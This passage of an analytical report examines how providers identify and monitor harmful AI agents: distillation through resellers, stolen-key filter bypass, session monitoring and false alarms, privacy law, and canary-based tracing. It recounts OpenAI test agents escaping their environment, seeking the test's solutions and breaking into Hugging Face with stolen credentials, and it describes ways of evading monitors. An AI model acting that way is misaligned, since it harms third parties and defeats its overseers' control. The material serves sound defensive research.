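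Resale hid these campaigns only partly. Anthropic compared accounts and, in DeepSeek's case, found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

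This kind of detection relies on volume. Millions of requests aimed at the same few skills stand out even when they come from thousands of accounts, but one person running a harmful agent through a reseller produces no such pattern. Distillation is therefore easier to detect than most agent misuse, yet Anthropic still recorded 16 million exchanges.

Anthropic published its conclusions but not the logs behind them, and it used the announcement to argue for US export controls on chips. But other companies have made similar reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts against Gemini.

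### The US advisory and the Chinese response

The White House took up the accusation in a memo in April 2026. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued at the time that distilled models' abilities might not hold up. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

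The advisory describes more routes than Anthropic did. Besides transfer stations, the six companies allegedly used cloud platforms, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The agencies advised AI companies to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, to share intelligence with cloud platforms and aggregators, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

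The advisory states some claims more confidently than its evidence supports. Its figure of tens of thousands of accounts in one network comes from industry disclosures, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's count. The advisory says the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them. At least one date also looks wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

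Responding to earlier American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

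Opening accounts under false names is the part of the distillation dispute that matters for oversight of agents, and neither common practice nor unsettled law excuses it. The argument that distillation is normal does have some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies and open-source groups commonly distil other systems in legitimate work, and that American labs themselves face lawsuits over the material they trained on. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

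The agencies' advice to secretly alter answers to suspected distillers is poorly suited to resale. They want the changes kept secret because a distiller who knew would switch to another route. But The Next Web observes that when a suspicion is mistaken, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. The provider would be likely to make that mistake often when many people's traffic is pooled, and an agent acting on subtly worse answers could do damage.

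### Stolen keys

A thief who copies an API key can also sell access. This defeats identity checks because the account holder is honest and verified, but somebody else is sending the requests.

In the best-known case, Microsoft sued a group in December 2024, accusing it of stealing keys from paying customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleged that the group built software to use the keys and get past the safety filters, then sold access to others, who generated harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the access it knew about and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

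Checking the account holders more carefully would not have helped here, because they were the victims. The lawsuit identified some of the sellers, but only about seven months after Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024. A company can justify that much effort against an organised group, but hardly against each buyer.

Okta and Anthropic both recommend short-lived credentials instead of permanent keys. These work well against theft, but they seem unlikely to stop grey-market resellers as well as Okta hopes when it presents them as an answer. A reseller that controls the account can keep requesting new credentials, and its customers never need to see them.

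### Restoring the link

A provider can authorise some resellers and pass its own duties on to them by contract. The contract would require the reseller to check its customers to the provider's standard, keep records, answer questions about a suspicious user within a set time, and impose the same terms on anyone it sells to. Microsoft's programme for cloud resellers already works partly like this. The reseller handles sales and billing, but each customer has a separate account and accepts an agreement with Microsoft. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud computing. American providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers, and stop dealing with resellers that didn't.

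Contracts work best on companies that want to stay in business. They would have changed little for the 17 shadow APIs, since most had no identifiable owner to sign one and OpenAI's terms already prohibit reselling keys. They could have made more difference to the distillation traffic that went through cloud platforms and aggregators, which are identifiable companies with lawyers and could lose their supply of models.

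The most useful term in such a contract would require the reseller to give each customer a separate random code and attach it to every request that customer makes. The provider would see the code but not the customer's name. It could then follow one customer's requests over time, limit or block that customer without disturbing the other 4,999, and ask the reseller for the customer's name if the matter is serious enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a field for such a code in their APIs and recommend codes that don't reveal a name or email address, but they have generally let businesses decide whether to fill it in.

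An honest aggregator that passed on these codes would have undone much of the concealment described in the advisory, because a lab sending a million requests through it would have appeared as a single customer with very heavy use. Codes might also have helped in the Microsoft case. If a company's own software always attaches a code, requests without one suggest that someone else has the key, at least until the thief learns to copy the format.

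A dishonest reseller can easily defeat the system by giving all its customers the same code or spreading one large customer over a thousand codes. A code that followed someone from one reseller to another would help providers catch more abuse, but it would also let them build a much fuller record of innocent people. For privacy, separate codes for each reseller seem the better default, even though a banned user can then start again with another reseller.

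Audits could catch some dishonest resellers. The provider, or an outside firm, can buy access like any other customer and check whether its requests arrive with a consistent code. The auditor can also ask for the identity records behind a random sample of codes. Fingerprinting can show whether the reseller is serving the model it sells, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating such tests because sellers can change models at any time. Independent websites now offer similar checks to buyers. Some sellers display "model verification passed" badges, which prove little when the seller awards them to itself. In February, Anthropic listed responses such as better detection and stricter verification for educational and startup accounts, but did not include audits of resellers.

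Test purchases would also help against unauthorised sellers. A provider that sent recognisable requests through a shadow API could see which of its accounts they came from and close them. It would probably find only some of the accounts the seller uses each time, and it would not see requests that the seller diverted to another company's model.

The most common remedy is to cut resellers off. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a 2026 WIRED report, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company works to detect and disrupt proxy networks, and Chinese users often complain of suspensions without warning. When a network has 20,000 accounts and a supplier of new ones, closing accounts mainly raises the seller's costs. Four of the 17 shadow APIs did disappear, but Zhang and colleagues don't know why. An authorised reseller would take the threat of being cut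 off far more seriously. The provider could first give it a deadline to fix the problem, so that the reseller's honest customers had time to move their agents.

Providers could also reduce the demand for unauthorised access. Zhang and colleagues suggest lower prices for academics, sponsored access for research, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the requests. People who use a shadow API only because the official service costs too much or doesn't accept their card could then become ordinary customers whom the provider can identify. People in countries where the provider refuses to sell still couldn't become customers, so they will keep looking for resellers that don't check where they are.

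## Watching usage for harmful agents

Identity checks and reseller contracts help a provider learn who its customers are, but the provider has to examine the requests a customer's agent sends to the model to tell whether the agent is harmful.

Suppose an agent lists the machines on a company's network, finds a password in a configuration file, logs in to a database server and copies the customer records. A systems administrator might routinely do any one of these things, and a firm hired to test the network's security might do all of them, as might a thief. A filter that checks one message at a time will probably let every step through. To do better, a provider has to look at longer stretches of an agent's work, which usually means keeping more of its customers' text.

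### The stages of monitoring

A provider monitors usage through its logs, which always record the account, the model, the time and the number of tokens because billing requires them. These records can show that an agent ran all night, but not what it did. To see that, the provider also needs the operator's instructions, the model's tool calls and the results that the agent program sends back. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include this text and the output of OpenAI's classifiers, for up to 30 days. Google Cloud keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 90 days.

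A *classifier*, often a small model, then scores each request or answer for particular kinds of content, such as instructions for making a weapon. It can stop an answer before the agent receives it, and it will catch an operator who openly asks for ransomware. Its input may also include more than one step, because an agent usually resends the earlier conversation with each request. But agent programs shorten long conversations by summarising the older steps, and the summary may omit the step that mattered.

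Longer sessions are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless session of 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of such sessions, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless request in 5,000. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the true figure would be below 40%, but a filter that works well for a chatbot can still raise far too many false alarms for an agent.

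The next stage reviews the whole session in order. A reviewing model can compare the operator's instructions with the tool calls and detect that the agent left the project folder or, in an example from OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), carried on after the operator told it to stop. It can also detect repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A filter that checks each request separately would record hundreds of unrelated refusals and might miss the one success.

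The company running the model can also examine the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, which may show that an agent is looking for a way around a restriction. A routing service often can't do this because OpenAI passes on only summaries of the reasoning, as Ansari notes, and Google's API returns only a cryptographic signature. Innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that an agent is harmless, though, because research that Ansari cites found that models' written reasoning sometimes doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

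Comparing sessions across several days and accounts can reveal harm that no single session shows. Anthropic cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that become visible only across many requests. If an account is suddenly used at different hours and on unfamiliar systems, someone may have stolen its key. If several new accounts send requests about the same company's servers, one operator may control them all. An operator can also spread work across accounts and providers, so that no single company's logs contain all of it.

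Finally, a person reviews the sessions that software can't settle. The reviewer can read what the agent asked for, but needs a contract or a phone call to confirm that the network's owner agreed to it. Google's staff may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts. Amazon emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend customers who don't answer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft warns customers who arrange to avoid human review that it may detect abuse less accurately.

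### Why most alarms are false

Harmful sessions are probably rare, so even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

A second detector that examines only the flagged sessions can remove most of the false alarms. If it catches 90% of the harmful sessions that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 100 harmless sessions remain. The table also shows the reviewers' time, assuming ten minutes for each alarm.

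| Detectors | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| Two, making unrelated mistakes | 86 | 100 | 46% | 31 hours |
| Two, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 850 hours |

If the million sessions all arrived in one day, a provider with one detector would need about 210 people to read alarms for eight hours. With two detectors that make unrelated mistakes, it would need four people but would miss 14 harmful sessions instead of five.

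The last row shows how much depends on the two detectors being independent. Two classifiers that read the same text will probably both mistake an authorised security test for a break-in. The second should use different evidence, such as the account's history or whether the provider has approved the customer for security work.

The figure of 100 harmful sessions is invented. Providers don't know the real number because they can't count the harmful sessions they miss. If only ten of the million sessions were harmful, the two detectors together would be correct in about 8% of the sessions they flagged.

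Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry trigger in under 5% of sessions. In a million sessions, that could mean as many as 50,000, far too many for people to read. Anthropic can tolerate this rate because a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked questions, so innocent customers still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

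Closing accounts automatically would be much harder to justify. With one detector, a provider would cut off about 105 innocent sessions for every harmful one, and even with two it would be wrong slightly more often than right. Software can therefore reasonably take small steps that are easy to undo, such as switching models or pausing an agent before a risky tool call, but a person should review the evidence before the provider closes an account.

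### How four companies build their filters

Ansari compared the filters at four large providers and found four different designs.

| Company | The filter | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails, a paid layer around the model | The customer chooses the categories of harm and the thresholds |
| Anthropic | Checks on Anthropic's servers against its usage policy; the customer's program receives a notice when one blocks an answer | Anthropic |
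| OpenAI | A free Moderation API that checks text, and optional checks on inputs, outputs and tools in its kit for building agents | The developer decides whether to use them |
| Google | Four categories of harm with five possible thresholds each, plus fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data | The customer, except for the fixed filters |

Filters that the customer controls are useful to honest businesses, such as a hotel that wants to stop guests from talking its booking agent into something embarrassing. But a malicious operator will leave the filter off, so only checks that the provider runs itself can catch them. OpenAI runs some of these checks in addition to the optional tools in the table, as its logs of classifier results show.

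Anthropic's design is the hardest of the four for a customer to switch off, but Ansari also calls it opaque, and outsiders can't easily check how well it works. All four designs would satisfy a law that merely required "output filtering", although they offer very different protection against a harmful agent.

Ansari's taxonomy of 20 ways to monitor, verify and restrict the use of models includes these filters. For 15 of the 20, at least one large provider already has the underlying technology in production. The other five include cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer and a record of the electricity each request uses.

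Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using academic papers and the companies' documentation, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and choosing a rating one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 counting near misses as partial agreement and 0.53 otherwise. Ansari acknowledges that seven ratings are too few to support strong conclusions from either number. The ratings show whether a company sells or runs the technology, not how many harmful agents it catches.

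Ansari then asked which of the 20 mechanisms would be adequate against various opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state-level *deployer*, meaning an organisation that runs the model itself, none was adequate, though three offered partial protection. Most fail because such a deployer has its own machines and doesn't need the provider, so no improvement in monitoring would help. For a state that sends its agents through a commercial host, the more relevant result is the three out of 20.

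### When a cloud platform hosts another company's model

A developer that keeps its weights private can make monitoring a condition of hosting its model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required hosts to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers who wanted the model through Amazon Bedrock had to let Amazon send this text to Anthropic, whose staff could review it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier models, this text had stayed inside AWS.

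Amazon has since taken over the monitoring. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and its staff may review that traffic, but none of it goes to Anthropic. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Bedrock refuses the request. Amazon monitors other models less closely. It didn't change its rules for older Claude models, and for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags.

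Google Cloud similarly logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI". It also runs a classifier for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Claude, separately from Anthropic's filters.

If the text stays with the cloud platform, customers don't have to trust another company with it. But nobody can then easily compare accounts on different platforms, so each company may see only part of a campaign like the distillation Anthropic reported. The companies could still share alerts about suspicious accounts without sharing the text.

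### Monitoring without handing over the text

Large customers disliked Anthropic's new data retention requirement, since banks and hospitals often can't let another company store their records. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic backed away from the requirement after businesses complained. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to look for misuse across several interactions while still offering zero data retention.

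In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes, the customer keeps the logs in cloud storage it controls, and the provider's software searches them for signs of misuse. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go to the customer's own staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review anything. OpenAI's scheme, Private Safety Processing, also tells OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act, but OpenAI's staff can't see the text.

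Anthropic's arrangement works well when the cause is a careless operator, an agent that has departed from its instructions or a thief using a stolen key. In these cases the customer wants the problem to stop, and its security team knows its systems better than Anthropic does. But if the customer is malicious, the alarm only warns it that its activity has been detected. This risk is probably small for now, because Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations and designed it with large banks and other well-known companies. The risk would grow if Anthropic opened the scheme to everyone.

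OpenAI can still act against a malicious customer, but it has to do so without seeing the evidence. Unless customers chose to show it what had happened, it would be closing accounts based on alarms alone. If those alarms were right 46% of the time, as in the example above, it would be wrong slightly more often than right. When OpenAI needs to investigate a customer for severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention for that customer on particular models so that its staff can read flagged text. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a malicious customer time to leave.

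There is also a gap until Anthropic finishes its scheme, because eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. On Bedrock, this lasts until the end of 2026. Anthropic says that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, but it has accepted this limitation for several months for some of its largest customers.

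### Whether routing services and small hosts can do this

Large providers can spread the cost of monitoring over much more revenue than a router can. At OpenRouter's 2025 margin, a router earns about five cents on a session that costs the customer $1. If reviewing an alarm costs $5 in wages, reviewing every alarm from the single detector above would cost about $50,000 per million sessions, or five cents a session, which is all the router earns. With the second detector, the reviews would cost about a tenth of a cent per session.

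Human review is therefore affordable if the software is good enough, but a classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the model itself would take about two-fifths of the router's margin. Free tools include OpenAI's Moderation API, which keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of what it checks, and open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. However, their makers designed them mainly to recognise harmful writing, so they would be better at detecting a bomb recipe than the agent copying customer records at the start of this section.

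A small host can probably run a free filter on each request and simple checks on billing records, such as looking for new accounts that immediately run at full speed. It could review whole sessions only for a random sample and for accounts that these checks flag. This would miss a careful operator, but it is much better than no monitoring.

A router that promises not to store text may still be able to record a classifier's result for each request, but it can't check that result later or search old sessions when someone reports a harmful agent. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. If one of those customers is a router that also stores nothing, neither company can review what an agent did.

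It would make sense for hosts and routers to divide the work of monitoring. Hosts have the model's reasoning and can afford better classifiers, so they could scan the text and send alerts to the router with the code that identifies the customer. The router sees a customer's requests to every host, so it could detect when three hosts had each raised a minor alert about the same customer. It would need to keep only the alerts and the codes, which reveal far less than the text.

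### Privacy and the US Constitution

An agent's requests can contain much more private material than a chatbot's. A person chooses what to type into a chatbot, but an agent may send whole files, emails or patient records that belong to people who have never heard of the provider. Ansari considers monitoring at this level legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow enough monitoring to be effective.

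Providers reply that they keep the text only briefly and that software does most of the reading. Anthropic deletes it after 30 days except in rare cases, allows only a small group of approved staff to read flagged conversations, and records each access in a log that those staff can't alter. Short retention limits what a thief or a curious employee could find. But the exceptions include conversations that the software flags, and the example above suggests that nearly all of those could belong to innocent people. With one detector, staff would read 9,999 harmless sessions to find 95 harmful ones. Adding a second detector would reduce the number of harmless sessions they read to 100. Reducing false alarms may do more for privacy than shortening retention from 30 days to 20.

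In the United States, monitoring also raises a Fourth Amendment objection, mainly when the government requires it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines proposals to make cloud companies watch for dangerous training runs. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and by companies acting on its behalf, but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. Courts have readily accepted such reasons in cases about child sexual abuse images. Facebook, for instance, only had to state that it had an independent business purpose for searching. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court distinguished Google's duty to report images it already knew about from a duty to search for them.

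Lu concludes that records of who bought how much computing probably have no Fourth Amendment protection, but that customers can reasonably expect privacy for content they have encrypted so that the cloud company can't read it. Her argument about content is weaker for agents, because their operators send readable text to companies that often announce that they monitor for abuse. Courts disagree, though, about whether customers give up their right to privacy by accepting a company's terms. In *United States v. Warshak*, the court held that email users kept that right even though the provider's terms let it look at their messages.

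Her objection to compelled searches applies to AI agents almost unchanged. If a law ordered every host to scan every request, a court could well treat the hosts as government agents. The monitoring that providers already do for their own reasons is much less open to this objection, as is a duty to report serious misuse they have already found.

In some states, the police may need a warrant to read an agent session that only software has examined. Two federal appeals courts, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, found that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened material that its software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reached the opposite conclusion. Needing a warrant seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping employees from reading customers' text, although it could cause delay during an attack.

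Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. A duty to report names, payments and amounts of computing would probably survive because these are plain facts, but a duty to judge whether a customer's purpose is malicious would face stricter scrutiny. Lu argues that forcing a company to build a way into its own encrypted systems would probably be unconstitutional, though the courts have never decided this. In 2016 Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court fully resolved the dispute.

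That argument would matter most for hosts that run models inside sealed hardware so that even their own staff can't read the requests. These hosts may still be able to monitor usage without a back door. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption and sealed hardware with attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Safety checks could then run without people routinely reading the text. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems. Because nobody at the provider can read the text, a customer who disputes an alarm may have to hand it over.

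## Tracing a harmful agent back to an account

A harmful agent that gets past a provider's monitoring may still be obvious to its victim. The victim sees the messages the agent sends or the files it copies, but usually can't tell who deployed the agent or which company runs its model. The provider can look up the account, but may not know anything has gone wrong. Even if the victim reports the agent to the right provider, the provider has to find one session among thousands or millions running at the same time.

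### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could attack computer systems, and the agents went looking for the test's solutions. Each company detected part of the activity. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

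| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | The intrusion had not begun | Two alerts showed agents misusing an internal software server; staff let the test continue after the first, took the server offline after the second, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 16 July | Detected and contained the intrusion, told law enforcement, and announced that an AI agent was responsible but that it didn't know which model the agent used | Had not noticed that its agents had reached Hugging Face |
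| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI, which asked as a customer whether the intrusion affected its data | Knew about the intrusion but not its own part in it |
| 19 July | Still didn't know whose agent it was | A new alert led to the same security test, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that one of OpenAI's server names appeared in its own investigation | Found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face |

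The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that the companies first discussed the hack around 20 July. This fits OpenAI's account if the message on 17 July was only a customer's enquiry.

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. But the agents had used other people's exposed credentials and passed data through other companies' services, so many of the accounts in those records belonged to bystanders. The investigations were connected because both companies held the same stolen credentials.

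OpenAI was the agents' operator, developer and host, and it was already investigating them. If one of its customers had deployed them, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate, and Hugging Face wouldn't have known which provider to ask.

### Planting a signal and searching for it

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the account. An agent has to send its model much of what it reads, so anyone who can put a canary, or distinctive signal, in front of the agent can also get it into the provider's logs. Suppose an agent is running a romance scam and one of its targets goes to the police:

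1. An investigator takes over the conversation and works a canary into a reply, such as an invented reference code.
2. The investigator notes when the agent received the reply and allows some time on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. The investigator sends the canary and the time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match.
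5. The provider investigates the matches itself or, where the law allows, passes them to the investigator.

If the investigator can't contact the agent, they can leave the canary where the agent will probably go next. An agent working through a company's staff list will soon reach the next name, and one scanning a network will reach the next machine. The investigator can set up a file there that records when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

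Sometimes the victim doesn't need to plant anything, because any long string the agent has read will work if no other session in the time window contains it. Hugging Face could have replaced one of its stolen credentials, then sent the old one to providers and asked them to find any session that contained it. OpenAI could then have found its own agents sooner, but only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' traffic. The search might also have led to Hugging Face itself, whose staff had sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. A narrow time window would help to separate the attack from the analysis.

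Police have already used the text of ChatGPT conversations to find the account behind them. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an investigation into websites sharing child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers he received. The government then obtained a warrant for data from the account that matched them, and OpenAI apparently supplied it.

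### Exact text and meaning

A random code almost never appears in another session by chance. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations, and every random identifier they planted in websites built for hacking exercises. But ordinary software can lose a code before it reaches the model. A phone agent's speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent that summarises web pages may leave it out. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the visible codes the researchers reported still got through more than 60% of the time.

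Exact codes are also unreliable against an operator who wants to avoid being traced. Chocron and colleagues therefore tested canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the apparent purpose of a web page. Each is common on its own, so the investigator plants several together. For conversations, the researchers listed 30 writing habits and chose some at random. Even if the list is public, the operator doesn't know which of the 142,506 possible sets of five the investigator picked. The provider uses a classifier to look for the chosen habits and counts a session as a match if the classifier finds enough of them.

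The researchers tested the method in three settings. They generated about 200,000 conversations with a small language model, altered real web pages to suggest particular kinds of site, and had an agent attempt 15 hacking exercises on websites altered in the same way. The table shows the results with five canaries.

| Setting | Canaries that had to match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found when the operator resisted |
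|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% to 96.2% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% to 83.1% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% to 92.9% |

The lower figures in the last column are for an operator who knew the full list of possible canaries. The method would miss four out of five of that operator's conversations. Planting more canaries helps. In runs with nine canaries, of which four had to match, the researchers found 47% of such conversations. Resisting can also make the agent worse at its task. In one set of runs, the agent solved 17% of the hacking exercises instead of 39%, although the solve rate varied a lot between runs even when nobody resisted.

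The recovery rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material to analyze, and the researchers didn't control for length. They also had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for measuring false matches, so one session changes the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a provider's real logs.

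### How many innocent sessions would match

If 10,000 conversations are active at one provider when the scam agent receives the canaries, a test with a false-match rate of 1.5% would flag about 150 unrelated conversations. It would also flag the scam agent's conversation 96% of the time. A stricter test, which uses nine canaries and requires six to match, has a false-match rate of 0.20%. It would flag about 20 unrelated conversations, but would flag the scam agent's only 79% of the time. Even then, fewer than one in 25 matches would be correct.

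A provider with a million active conversations would get about 2,000 false matches at the stricter setting. Asking more providers also adds false matches, because any match from a provider that doesn't serve the agent is false.

If the agent is still talking, it may be better to repeat the looser test with a fresh set of five canaries. If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times, and the right one would match both times in 93% of cases. The mistakes would probably overlap somewhat because people keep their writing habits. But in one of the researchers' tests, a marked conversation matched a search for a different set of canaries only 1.9% of the time, so a second round should still remove most false matches.

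The provider can also compare the remaining sessions with the victim's records. If the agent sent the victim ten messages, the right session should contain similar model answers from about the same times. One person spending ten minutes on each session could check 20 in under three and a half hours.

Until someone has done this, a match is a good reason to preserve the logs and investigate, but not to punish anyone automatically. Even a correct match proves only that the session read the planted text. A thief may be using the account's key, or instructions hidden in a web page may have redirected an honest customer's agent. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, after what OpenAI considers a clear and serious violation, it blocks the code a business uses to identify the user, and it currently can't unblock individual codes.

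### Following the trail through routers and resellers

If the agent uses a routing service, the host's search leads to the router's account, and the router then has to work out which customer sent the request. To do this, it needs a record of the time, the customer, the host it chose and the host's reference number for the request, but not the text.

OpenRouter already has some of the information it would need to trace an agent to an account. It keeps activity logs that customers can't delete. It keeps prompts only if a customer opts in, so it can't otherwise search old traffic for a canary. When a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled code. The code can distinguish a customer's individual users if the customer labels them; otherwise, they all share one code. Vercel's routing service also passes user codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway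 Safety Identifiers*. A host could use these codes to tell the router which customer to look for.

Tracing can also work when a router spreads one agent's requests across several hosts, because more than one host may find the canaries in the conversation the agent resends. Two matches that lead to the same customer of the router are much stronger evidence than either alone.

Tracing a request through a chain of resellers requires each one to record which customer sent it and to disclose this when asked. If a shadow API mixes its customers' requests without recording who sent them, investigators can trace a request only as far as the account the API used, which may belong to one of its suppliers. Records may also be deleted before investigators reach the reseller that holds them. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days when a government asks, and for another 90 if asked again, but a reseller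 further along the chain may delete its records before anyone contacts it. Authorised resellers' contracts should therefore set a minimum time for keeping records of who sent each request, probably several months. Keeping these records would be much less intrusive than keeping the text of the requests.

Zero data retention is a different problem because it leaves the host no text to search. OpenRouter's customers can limit their requests to zero-retention hosts with a single setting, so an operator who expects to be investigated can easily do so. A host could still look for a canary as the text passes through if the investigator warned it in advance. This would take little computation for an exact code but much more for canaries carried by meaning, since the host would have to run a classifier on every session. It also wouldn't help a victim who discovered the attack only afterward.

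Chocron and colleagues suggest keeping the classifier's inputs briefly for these searches. OpenRouter already treats zero retention as compatible with temporary copies that a host keeps in memory to speed up repeated prompts. A host that wanted to search such copies for harmful agents should say so in its terms, because customers who chose zero retention may not expect it.

### Identifiers that agents declare in advance

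Alternatively, agents could identify themselves before anything goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running agent a unique identifier that is cryptographically hard to forge. The identifier could link to the person or company responsible for the agent, much as a licence plate links to a car's registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

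Declared identifiers have several advantages over canaries. They don't require anyone to search innocent people's sessions, and they work for local models, which leave nothing in a provider's logs. They can also connect incidents on different websites and link an agent to the helper agents it created. A website that noticed an honest company's agent sending far too many requests could contact the company within minutes.

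The main weakness of identifiers is that a malicious operator won't declare one, or will use a stolen one. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but Chan and colleagues note that this is difficult for sites that also serve ordinary software, which has no identifier. Identifiers probably wouldn't have exposed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since those agents used other people's credentials.

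Identifiers also create privacy and security risks. If records of an agent's activity leaked, an attacker could learn which services it uses and plant malicious instructions there. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, so Chan and colleagues don't think every agent should have to be linked to a person. Identifiers seem most useful for business agents that make purchases or sign contracts, because their operators want others to trust them. Canaries are more useful for finding agents whose operators have stayed anonymous.

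### Who may ask for a search

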